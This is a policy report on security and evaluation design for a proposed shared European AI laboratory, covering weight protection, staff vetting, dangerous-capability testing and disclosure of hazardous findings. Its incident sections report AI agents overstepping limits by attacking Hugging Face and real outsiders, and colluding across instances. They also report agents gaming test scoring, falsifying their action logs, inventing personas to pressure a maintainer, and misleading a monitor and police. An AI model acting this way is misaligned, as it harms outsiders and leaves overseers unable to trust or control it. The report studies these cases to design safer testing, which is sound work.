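The standard also calls for AI chips that hide a model's data from the host computer, encrypt whatever they send to one another and resist tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of these functions, and that commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so buyers have to request them while a chip is still being designed. EFAI is unusually well placed to do so because the chip designer AMD is one of its partners.

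Staff would be divided into five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and people in the top two levels would also be interviewed. Staff with more access would have more obligations. Those at level three and above would have to report foreign contacts, those at level four and above would also have to announce their travel, and those at level five would also have to accept limits on where they could work afterwards.

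### A visitor at SL3 and at SL5

At SL3, a researcher in Helsinki who wants to examine a restricted model for hidden hacking skills could probably log in remotely, send experiments to the laboratory's machines and receive the results after staff had checked them.

At SL5 the researcher would have to travel to the laboratory, because the network has no outside connections. Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. A single visitor could therefore occupy two of the laboratory's most trusted employees for the whole day. The standard also bans interactive programming next to the weights, so someone would have to test and sign new code each time the researcher wanted to change the experiment.

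Outside data causes another problem. The standard treats all of it, including test questions, as a possible attack on the model, and requires staff to hold it in a separate area until they have screened it. If a researcher wants to test whether the model resists manipulation, the test will consist of the kind of material that the screening should catch, and a person would have to clear it by hand.

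Member countries could reduce travel by building secure rooms in their own capitals. The standard allows distant offices if they meet the same requirements and each connection passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. However, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states. Weight enclaves in different buildings must not be connected, so staff would have to make any large transfers by carrying encrypted drives between them.

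This would be awkward for EFAI, which expects to use public computers in several countries. Training a restricted model across several of those sites might not be feasible under the standard, and using even one would require agreement on who is responsible for what. American draft guidance from 2026 treats security in a shared AI data centre as a joint task for the operator, the users and the model's owner, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft leaves buildings and personnel to later work, so it doesn't yet help much with visitors.

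SL5 would also end any hosted service for outsiders. Juijn and colleagues thought the restricted tier in CFG's plan might eventually need SL5. If so, member countries would lose remote access just when the laboratory's models had become most important.

#### Mixed nationalities

The draft standard lists as open questions how to screen people who are not American citizens and how to screen staff in offices abroad. It also expresses doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. A laboratory that belongs to seven governments has an advantage because those governments already run clearance systems. But these systems are designed for people doing long-term government work. In the United States, for example, RAND's work on personnel vetting explains that an applicant needs a government agency as a sponsor and official duties that require access to secrets. A visitor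 on a three-month project may have no such sponsor or duties.

A laboratory that borrows an American model also risks losing access to it. In June 2026, American controls required a licence for any foreigner to use Anthropic's best models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees, as Khawam and Schnabel recount. At a European laboratory, a similar order could stop nearly all the staff from using a borrowed model. The laboratory should at least know each user's nationality, so that it can comply with an order about one group without closing the model to everyone else.

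Khawam and Schnabel propose vetting employees according to risk. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of official watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons and cyberattacks would also answer questions about their contacts abroad, and the few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. This suits a multinational laboratory better than the SL5 standard does, since visitors could do useful work without entering the most sensitive group.

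### How long would it take to copy a model?

The limit on outgoing data may be the most useful SL5 measure for a laboratory that will never reach SL5, because it slows a theft that nobody has noticed. An illustrative example shows how much difference it makes. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 GB, or 6.4 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10 megabits a second, copying it takes

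6.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 640,000 seconds,

which is about 7.4 days. If the hardware lets out only 1 GB a day, the same theft takes 800 days. By then the model would probably be out of date, and the laboratory would have had more than two years to notice.

This calculation assumes that the thief needs the full-size file and can copy it from only one place. A thief who could first compress the weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, would need 200 days. If seven countries each kept a copy behind its own 1 GB limit, someone with access to all seven could take a different part from each and have the full-size model in about 114 days. The limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

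A bigger weakness is that the limit on outgoing data does little to protect small models. A specialised biology model with 7 billion weights would take up 14 GB, so a thief could copy it in two weeks without exceeding the limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave, and that a laboratory otherwise needs different controls.

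A thief may not need the weights either. In *distillation*, someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six companies based in China of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A daily limit of one gigabyte would hardly hinder distillation, since a gigabyte holds more than 150 million words of plain text. The laboratory would have to monitor what people ask as well as how much data they take.

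The one-gigabyte daily limit would affect honest researchers sooner than people trying to distill the model. A model of this size might produce 16,000 activations in each of 120 layers for every token it reads, or almost 4 MB at two bytes each. A researcher exporting all of them would reach the limit after about 260 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The laboratory can avoid most of this problem by running the analysis alongside the model and releasing only the result. This works well when researchers know what they are looking for, but less well when they want to explore.

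### How many people should have access?

A similar sum applies to people. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that everyone with access to the weights has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, and that one person's behaviour has no effect on another's. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 18 per cent a year for 200 people and about 2 per cent for 20. Over a five-year programme, the figures rise to about 63 and 10 per cent.

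The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and there is no good figure to replace it. Even the vetting of pathogen workers yields only a count of refusals, which is little help in estimating how many approved people would steal something. People's decisions also aren't independent. A foreign intelligence service may approach several members of the same team, and a badly run laboratory can anger many employees at once. On the other hand, colleagues may notice a problem in time to stop it. The calculation also leaves out hackers and AI agents, some of which have escaped from their test environments.

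Requiring two people to approve any movement of the weights, as the SL5 standard does, should greatly reduce the risk of a leak. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of the 200 would be willing to leak in the same year is about 1.7 per cent, and they would still have to find each other. The benefit is probably smaller than this figure suggests, because a foreign service that had recruited one of them would look for a second.

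The best way to reduce the number of people with access to the weights from 200 to 20 is to separate those who use the model from those who can move it. Visitors can then work through an interface without joining the smaller group. At SL5, however, this conflicts with the escort rule. If only those 20 people may accompany visitors into the Red Zone, the laboratory must either admit very few visitors or leave the 20 little time for other work.

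### Methods are harder to guard than weights

Data limits and two-person rules do little to protect algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extend the five security levels to these insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, July 2026). They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways insights could leak. The experts rated threats that involve people, such as careless conversation or recruitment by a foreign service, as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

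Valuable insights can be very small. The main idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Insights also exist in many places at once. The same training method may be in a program, a slide presentation and a chat message, and known to thirty engineers who need it for their work. Outsiders can work out some insights without a leak, by studying how a finished model behaves.

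A thief with the computers, data and engineers to train models might prefer to steal an algorithmic insight rather than weights, because the insight can improve every model they train from then on. A thief without those resources would gain more from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

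The main defence is to give each person only the part of a method that they need. At the lower security levels, this is mostly good office practice. At the top two, it could mean isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A company might accept these restrictions for a few projects, but a laboratory whose visitors come to learn and then go home could hardly apply them widely without giving up much of its purpose.

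An organisation can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and level 2 for insights. This would suit a laboratory that publishes, because it could describe most of its methods openly and still keep its weights secure. Protecting insights more strongly than weights would not work, since someone who steals the weights may be able to work out some of the methods from them.

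Some methods would still need protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after a model's main training, because these are often cheap and can improve models that anyone can download. If a visitor discovered such a technique for designing toxins, securing the laboratory's own weights would not help. The laboratory would have to restrict the finding while only a few people knew about it, which is difficult if visitors discuss their work informally.

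### Is it worth trying to stop a state?

There is a good case for doing much less than SL5. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. The consortium is due to release EUROPA's weights publicly in 2027, so security that could stop a foreign intelligence service would protect them for only some months.

Weights that are due for release still need some protection beforehand. A laboratory that tests its models properly may decide against releasing one, but that decision comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights. Someone could also tamper with the weights before publication, and everyone who downloaded the model would then receive the altered version. After release, the weights no longer need to be secret, but users will still want to know that their copy is genuine. The laboratory can easily help by publishing a digital fingerprint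 of the file.

Cost is an even stronger objection. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars, while EFAI's private partners have promised €160 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Very high security might also achieve little for a borrowed model, because a spy deterred by the laboratory's security could target the company that owns the model. Each extra copy still gives the spy another chance, so the laboratory should at least match the owner's security. The argument that a spy could go elsewhere doesn't apply to a dangerous model that the laboratory trained itself and that exists nowhere else.

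The laboratory may only have to delay a thief until open models catch up, and limiting outgoing data may be a practical way to do that. Some methods also give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them. It would therefore make sense to give each secret an expected end date and review it then. But this approach depends on other developers continuing to publish. If they stopped releasing the weights of models above a certain level of danger, a stolen model could remain uniquely useful for years.

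To limit the cost, Nevo proposes preparing for SL5 without adopting it everywhere. Governments could begin with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, and use these as emergency storage for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. EFAI's members could share one such facility and keep the main laboratory at SL3, where visitors can still work remotely. They would need to decide early, because a sealed building and suitable chips take years to obtain, while a laboratory may have only days to move a model after discovering that it is dangerous.

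## Can dangerous capabilities be tested safely in a shared laboratory?

A model can do damage without anyone stealing it. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers give it a harmful goal and the tools to pursue it, often with its safeguards switched off. During 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took hostile action against outside people and organisations that had no part in the tests. A shared laboratory would run similar tests close to the work of many other users.

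### From threat scenario to verdict

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a model could help a criminal with ordinary computer skills take over a water company's network. Testers usually begin with a threat model, which describes the attacker, the target and the steps the attacker could not manage alone. They also set a threshold, the result that would count as dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report on one of its models, presents the threat model and threshold before the test environment and results in its chapter on automated AI research. Setting the threshold first makes it harder to change after the results are known.

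The testers then turn the difficult steps into tasks. One kind is the capture-the-flag task, such as finding a code word (the "flag") on a practice server. A cyber range is a larger exercise on a simulated network. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and ends with taking control of a company's entire network. In biology, testers may ask about laboratory procedures or have people practise on a harmless organism.

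Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They give it suitable software, plenty of time and several attempts, and may use a version that does not refuse requests.

To measure how much the model helps, testers also need to know what people can do without it. In an illustrative trial, 40 volunteers attempt a task with the model and 40 attempt it with only a search engine. Twelve of the first group succeed and six of the second, but with groups this small, the true difference in success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percentage points in the search engine's favour to 33 in the model's. Halving that range would take four times as many volunteers. Estimating how long an expert would need (about 20 hours for "The Last Ones") takes far fewer resources, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner.

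Each attempt is easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not, but a few attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog's summary of AISI's results, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. From that result, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. An attacker may also need only one success. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

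Scorers should also read the logs before anyone compares the score with the threshold and reaches a verdict, because a model may cheat or fail on purpose. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating but concludes that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in the results.

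Each step leaves different material behind, and few people need all of it.

| Step | What is hazardous to hold | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An account of which steps stop attackers, and why | Test designers and security advisers; an outline is enough for others |
| Tasks | Realistic flaws, sensitive biology questions, answer keys | Designers and a second team that checks their work |
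| Elicitation | A model that does not refuse, and the methods that improved its performance | The engineers who run the tests |
| Comparison with people | Volunteers' successful plans, and what volunteers learned | Trial staff; an ethics committee needs the design |
| Scoring | Logs of successful attacks | Scorers, and the maintainers of any real software with a newly found flaw |
| Verdict | Little, if it leaves out the working | The laboratory's council, the model's owner and member governments |

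A visiting scientist could therefore help write tasks without seeing the logs, and a council member could vote on a model's release without seeing the answer key.

### Secret test items

Secret tasks are harder to game because they stay out of training data and agents can't look up the answers during the test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, were taking a test based on ExploitGym, a published set of hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents worked out a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks within hours. They also read the ExploitGym paper to guess how OpenAI would mark them, but guessed wrong and spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

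But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in a test. Some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of those. AISI made a related mistake in July 2026, when faulty test instructions led some agents to believe that there was no legitimate solution. If a test is secret, other scientists also cannot repeat the experiment, and no one can check a developer's claim that the questions were to blame for an unfavorable result.

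A laboratory could get some of the benefits of replication by having a second institute, preferably in another member country, run the secret tasks on the same model with its own staff. The laboratory could also publish similar but harmless tasks. If a model solved 80 per cent of the published tasks but only 50 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, it had probably seen the published ones in training. The laboratory would also need a steady supply of new tasks as models improve. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and about a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

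Ordinary scientists would still have to trust the two institutes for the most dangerous tests. That is a loss, but it seems smaller than the harm of publishing tested attack exercises with their answers.

### How government institutes test models

AISI depends on developers' cooperation. Because they trust it, it can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and measure what a model can do without them. A shared laboratory would need to earn the same trust before it could run comparable tests.

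In September 2025, its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead downloaded the weights of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and tested them on its own servers. It used public tests and private ones built with universities and other agencies. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. An institute can test open weights this way without getting the developer's permission or showing it the private questions, but other researchers can repeat only the public tests.

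The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Those experts will need somewhere to work, and a laboratory like EFAI could offer them secure machines and trained staff.

Several institutes have also tested models together. In July 2025 their international network published an exercise on AI agents, in which Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led those on cyberattacks. The main aim was to compare methods, which is useful because two teams can get different scores from the same model if one allows it more time or better tools. The exercise is weaker evidence that governments would share hazardous tests, since institutes can compare methods on fairly mild tasks and keep their most dangerous tests within their own countries.

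### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on its version of ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied them all with software. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and on 11 July they ran their own code on its servers.

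METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined it because they expected the information to help the group, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the falsifications it noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

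### Tests that reached real people

AISI had its own incident later the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had not told them what they must not do there. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

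The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. The team stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day AISI disabled access to the models for all users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

An outside partner that built hacking exercises for Anthropic told the models they were offline but mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic has identified four incidents in these exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name, copied that company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but carried on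 in most re-runs.

The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The actions that Anthropic reported in October were milder, but many of the tasks that led to them were unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server with a basic flaw, reaching data that required a token or a fee, evading limits on its web tool and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, briefed the White House and told each agency. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів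 на базі штучного інтелекту* that the agents had been looking for resources online and that one gave Philadelphia police false information about a murder.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reported. It had already changed its monitoring by then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some training, and that staff it had moved to security work could return to their old jobs only after meeting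 set criteria.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

#### How often does this happen?

The available figures vary widely. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) included actions outside the test, compared with one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs among the 141,000 transcripts it searched, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory running 100,000 tests a year would have about four runs involved in serious incidents.

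Neither rate is a good forecast. Many of Anthropic's 141,000 runs may never have had an internet connection, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents used them. This is a safety problem, and it also weakens the results, because attempts that can help one another don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

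### Many tenants on one network

OpenAI's agents had separate workspaces but shared a software supplier. A public supercomputer also has many shared parts, including storage, software libraries and the system that assigns jobs. Sharing them is efficient and usually harmless for ordinary research, but in a test of hacking skills, each one is a possible route to another agent or another tenant's files.

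Tenants can also endanger people outside the building. During the Hugging Face attack, agents used a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They could run code there because the customer had been hacked, but Modal's own systems were not breached. In a laboratory with hundreds of users, one badly protected project could be used in the same way to attack outsiders.

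The laboratory should therefore run dangerous agent tests on a separate group of machines, with no connection to visitors' storage or the internet. Reserving part of a public supercomputer would not be enough if that part still used shared services. Each batch of tests should have its own copy of any service it needs, and staff should wipe everything afterwards. This need not be prohibitively expensive, since testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training one. EFAI would have to buy or borrow machines only for these tests, in addition to the public computers it plans to use.

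Separation also limits the damage from a shutdown. AISI had to cut off every user of the models it was testing. If a shared laboratory had to do the same on a common system, a linguist in Warsaw could lose access because of a hacking test in Paris. Thousands of UK Biobank's researchers lost their platform in a similar way, because of a few people's exports.

The monitoring has to be separate too. Since agents can falsify records on machines they control, the laboratory should keep its main logs where no agent can reach them. It should also judge agents by their actions and be wary of their explanations. A monitor Anthropic tried that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted that everything was a simulation and the monitor accepted this too. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happened did better, and AISI discovered its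 incident from network traffic.

Some of these precautions belong in the open tier as well. A visitor who asks an agent to collect public statistics is not doing hazardous research, but Anthropic's October cases began with similar tasks. A laboratory could let such agents browse the web under live monitoring but require a person's approval before they submit forms or log in.

### What isolation costs

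AISI had a sensible reason for connecting its agents to the internet. Human attackers can search for advice and download software, so a model without these resources may fail a task it could complete outside the laboratory. The laboratory can avoid much of this problem by keeping a copy of common tools and manuals inside the closed network. The copy will go out of date, and testers will sometimes fail to predict what a model needs, but they can study failed runs and add missing tools before the next one.

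Some tests require a model to interact with people or websites, such as tests of whether it can trick employees into revealing a password. Paid volunteers can play the employees, and imitation websites can replace real ones. A connection limited to a few approved addresses may occasionally be worth the risk if someone monitors it, but the October cases suggest that agents will look for ways around such limits.

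Isolation makes it much harder to learn how a model would behave if the target were real. Anthropic built simulations of the 2026 incidents, and in one of them Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. But before doing so, the newer models always stated correctly that they were in a simulation, so the test does not show what they would do to a real company.

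A closed range, meaning a test network cut off from the internet, can measure reasonably well what a model is able to do, and that is enough for most dangerous-capability evaluations. For example, a government that wants to know whether criminals could use a model to attack a water company mainly needs to know the model's abilities. Whether a model would attack someone on its own initiative is a different question, and no laboratory should try to answer it by giving the model access to the internet.

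Telling a model that it is offline is not enough to make a test safe. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model had been told this at the start, and Mythos 5 kept treating the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. Before each batch of runs, someone other than the person who built the exercise should test whether the model can reach the internet.

#### Letting outsiders in

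Outside critics can examine a closed test environment only if the laboratory gives them access, and the terms can be restrictive, as they were for METR's inquiry at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their seven agreed questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They could not use the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the report noted every important cut. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in that time, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI.

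METR also did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. METR will have at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to talk to employees about confidential matters. A longer look is worthwhile because Anthropic's own account changed with further study. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after more experiments it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

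METR has called for companies to log incidents like these and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A shared laboratory could go further by settling the terms of these investigations before its first test. It could keep a list of vetted investigators from several member countries, give them the right to choose their own questions, and guarantee them access to the model and the logs. The investigators would have to work on site, which is inconvenient, but they could start without negotiating with the organisation they were investigating.

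Testing dangerous capabilities safely takes staff as well as equipment. A laboratory that can't afford separate computers, live monitoring and regular outside checks could still write the tasks and study the results, while a national institute with those safeguards runs the dangerous tests.

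## What should be published, and who sees the rest?

After a dangerous-capability evaluation, a laboratory has to decide who may read the results. Outsiders get no warning and cannot judge the quality of the test if the laboratory publishes nothing, but readers of the full logs may learn how to carry out an attack.

### Information hazards

The usual term for this problem is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that true information will cause harm as it spreads, or help someone cause harm. Careful research can be more hazardous than sloppy research because its findings are more likely to work.

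Several of Bostrom's categories apply to a test of whether a model can break into a water company. The exact commands that worked are a *data hazard*, because an attacker could copy them. Removing the logs that contain these commands does not always make a report safe. A remark that the model got in through the billing system is an *idea hazard*, because a skilled reader could work out the rest. Even a vague report can be an *attention hazard* if criminals learn from it that water companies are easier to attack than they had assumed.

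On its own, the concept favours secrecy, because almost any useful finding could help someone do harm. The laboratory also has to consider the people publication would protect.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much attackers and defenders gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would soon have found the same thing themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings more people to work on a fix, if a good fix exists, and if that fix quickly reaches everyone who needs it.

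In computer security these conditions often favour disclosure, because a software company can write a patch and send it to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same about their own work. A vaccine against a new virus, for example, takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

The speed of the fix matters most when other people are likely to find the same flaw. Suppose a laboratory keeps a flaw secret while engineers repair it, and a hostile group has a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering it independently. The chance that the group finds it within *n* months is

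1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each month of learning about a flaw that is being kept secret. The chance of this happening before the flaw is repaired is about 30 per cent if the repair takes seven months and 91 per cent if it takes four years. The 5 per cent is invented, but the comparison shows why secrecy works better for short periods. Over four years, it would probably only delay the attack. The delay could still be valuable if engineers repaired the most important systems first, but many of them would need to know that something was wrong.

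### HAWK, a flaw in something nobody used

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message or issued a program. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and NIST, the American standards agency, was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a better attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

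Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026. On 28 July it published the full method with working demonstration code, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody was using the scheme, so attackers had nothing to attack and defenders only had to drop a candidate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing could hardly have been better, because AI became good at this work while the world is still moving to new standards.

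Publication was an easy choice here. Anthropic acknowledged that a harder case might follow, and asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

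Moving to NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, would fix the weaknesses, but adoption will be slow. Both companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. American government bodies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The new standards will not protect messages that foreign agencies have already collected and stored, hoping to decrypt them later.

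Two companies found the same weaknesses independently, so others may well find them too. The companies therefore seem to have made a reasonable compromise by warning people to move while withholding the part that would help an attacker most.

The warning named no algorithm, but an expert would probably still infer from it that the best place to look is the older methods that the new standards replace. This attention hazard is worth accepting because the owners of vulnerable systems will not hurry to replace them without a reason.

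#### Should the research itself slow down?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, wanted more than restricted publication. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

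Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust modern cryptography because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it. It also argues that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Fortune disclosed alongside the article that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

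The companies' separate discoveries support Goldwasser's point about containment. But continuing the research creates more secrets to guard, and a mathematical idea is much easier to steal than a large model. A laboratory with weak security might reasonably decline to do it, even if the research should continue elsewhere. EFAI could leave the search for such weaknesses to better-protected institutions and concentrate on designing and testing replacements, most of which it could publish.

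### Who got a head start with Claude Mythos Preview?

With Claude Mythos Preview, the main hazard was the model itself. Anthropic had found that it could discover and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so they could repair their software before criminals had a comparable tool.

The restriction made sense if the model helped attackers more than defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws so they can repair them, while attackers also have to turn them into working attacks.

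The head start lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Many organisations were still unprepared. In August, more than 100 companies warned that defenders had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). OpenAI then similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

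Governments did not get equal access either. The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview, while the EU waited three months for Anthropic's most powerful model. In June, American controls interrupted foreign access. Governments need more than access for testing, because software such as a hospital's becomes safer only when someone finds and repairs its flaws. A shared laboratory should therefore offer early access to the people who maintain important software in every member country, including volunteers who cannot pay for it.

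### A graded report for one evaluation

A laboratory can write several versions of the same report rather than choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Suppose it has tested whether a model can take over a water company's practice network, and the model succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts. The laboratory had decided beforehand that more than 5 successes would count as dangerous.

| Reader | What they receive | When |
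|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of affected software | Any real flaw the model found, with a way to reproduce it | At once |
| Named outside reviewers | Tasks, answer keys, transcripts and supervised access to the model | Before the verdict |
| Member governments | Which steps the model can manage, which systems are at risk, how to protect them and when to expect fixes | With the verdict, or sooner if the danger is urgent |
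| The public | The verdict, threshold, score, method in outline, reviewers' names and a list of what is missing | Soon after the verdict |

The public version could report that the true success rate is plausibly between 17 and 42 per cent. It should also give the number of tasks, the time and tools allowed, and any reviewers' objections that the laboratory can safely print. It would leave out the route into the network. If even the choice of target was sensitive, it could refer to "essential services" until water companies had improved their defences.

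This arrangement provides the channel that was missing during the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, as long as the laboratory sets it up before the test.

#### Giving secrets an end date

Each withheld item should have its own date for public release. Google's Project Zero offers a working precedent for software flaws. The team gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw and normally publishes the details 30 days after a timely patch. The laboratory could release its test tasks when it stops using them, and its transcripts once models that anyone can download can do what the transcripts show.

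The material should become public on that date unless someone obtains an extension and publishes at least a brief reason. The laboratory might extend the secrecy of some material many times, particularly in biology, where a dangerous procedure may remain useful to attackers for decades.

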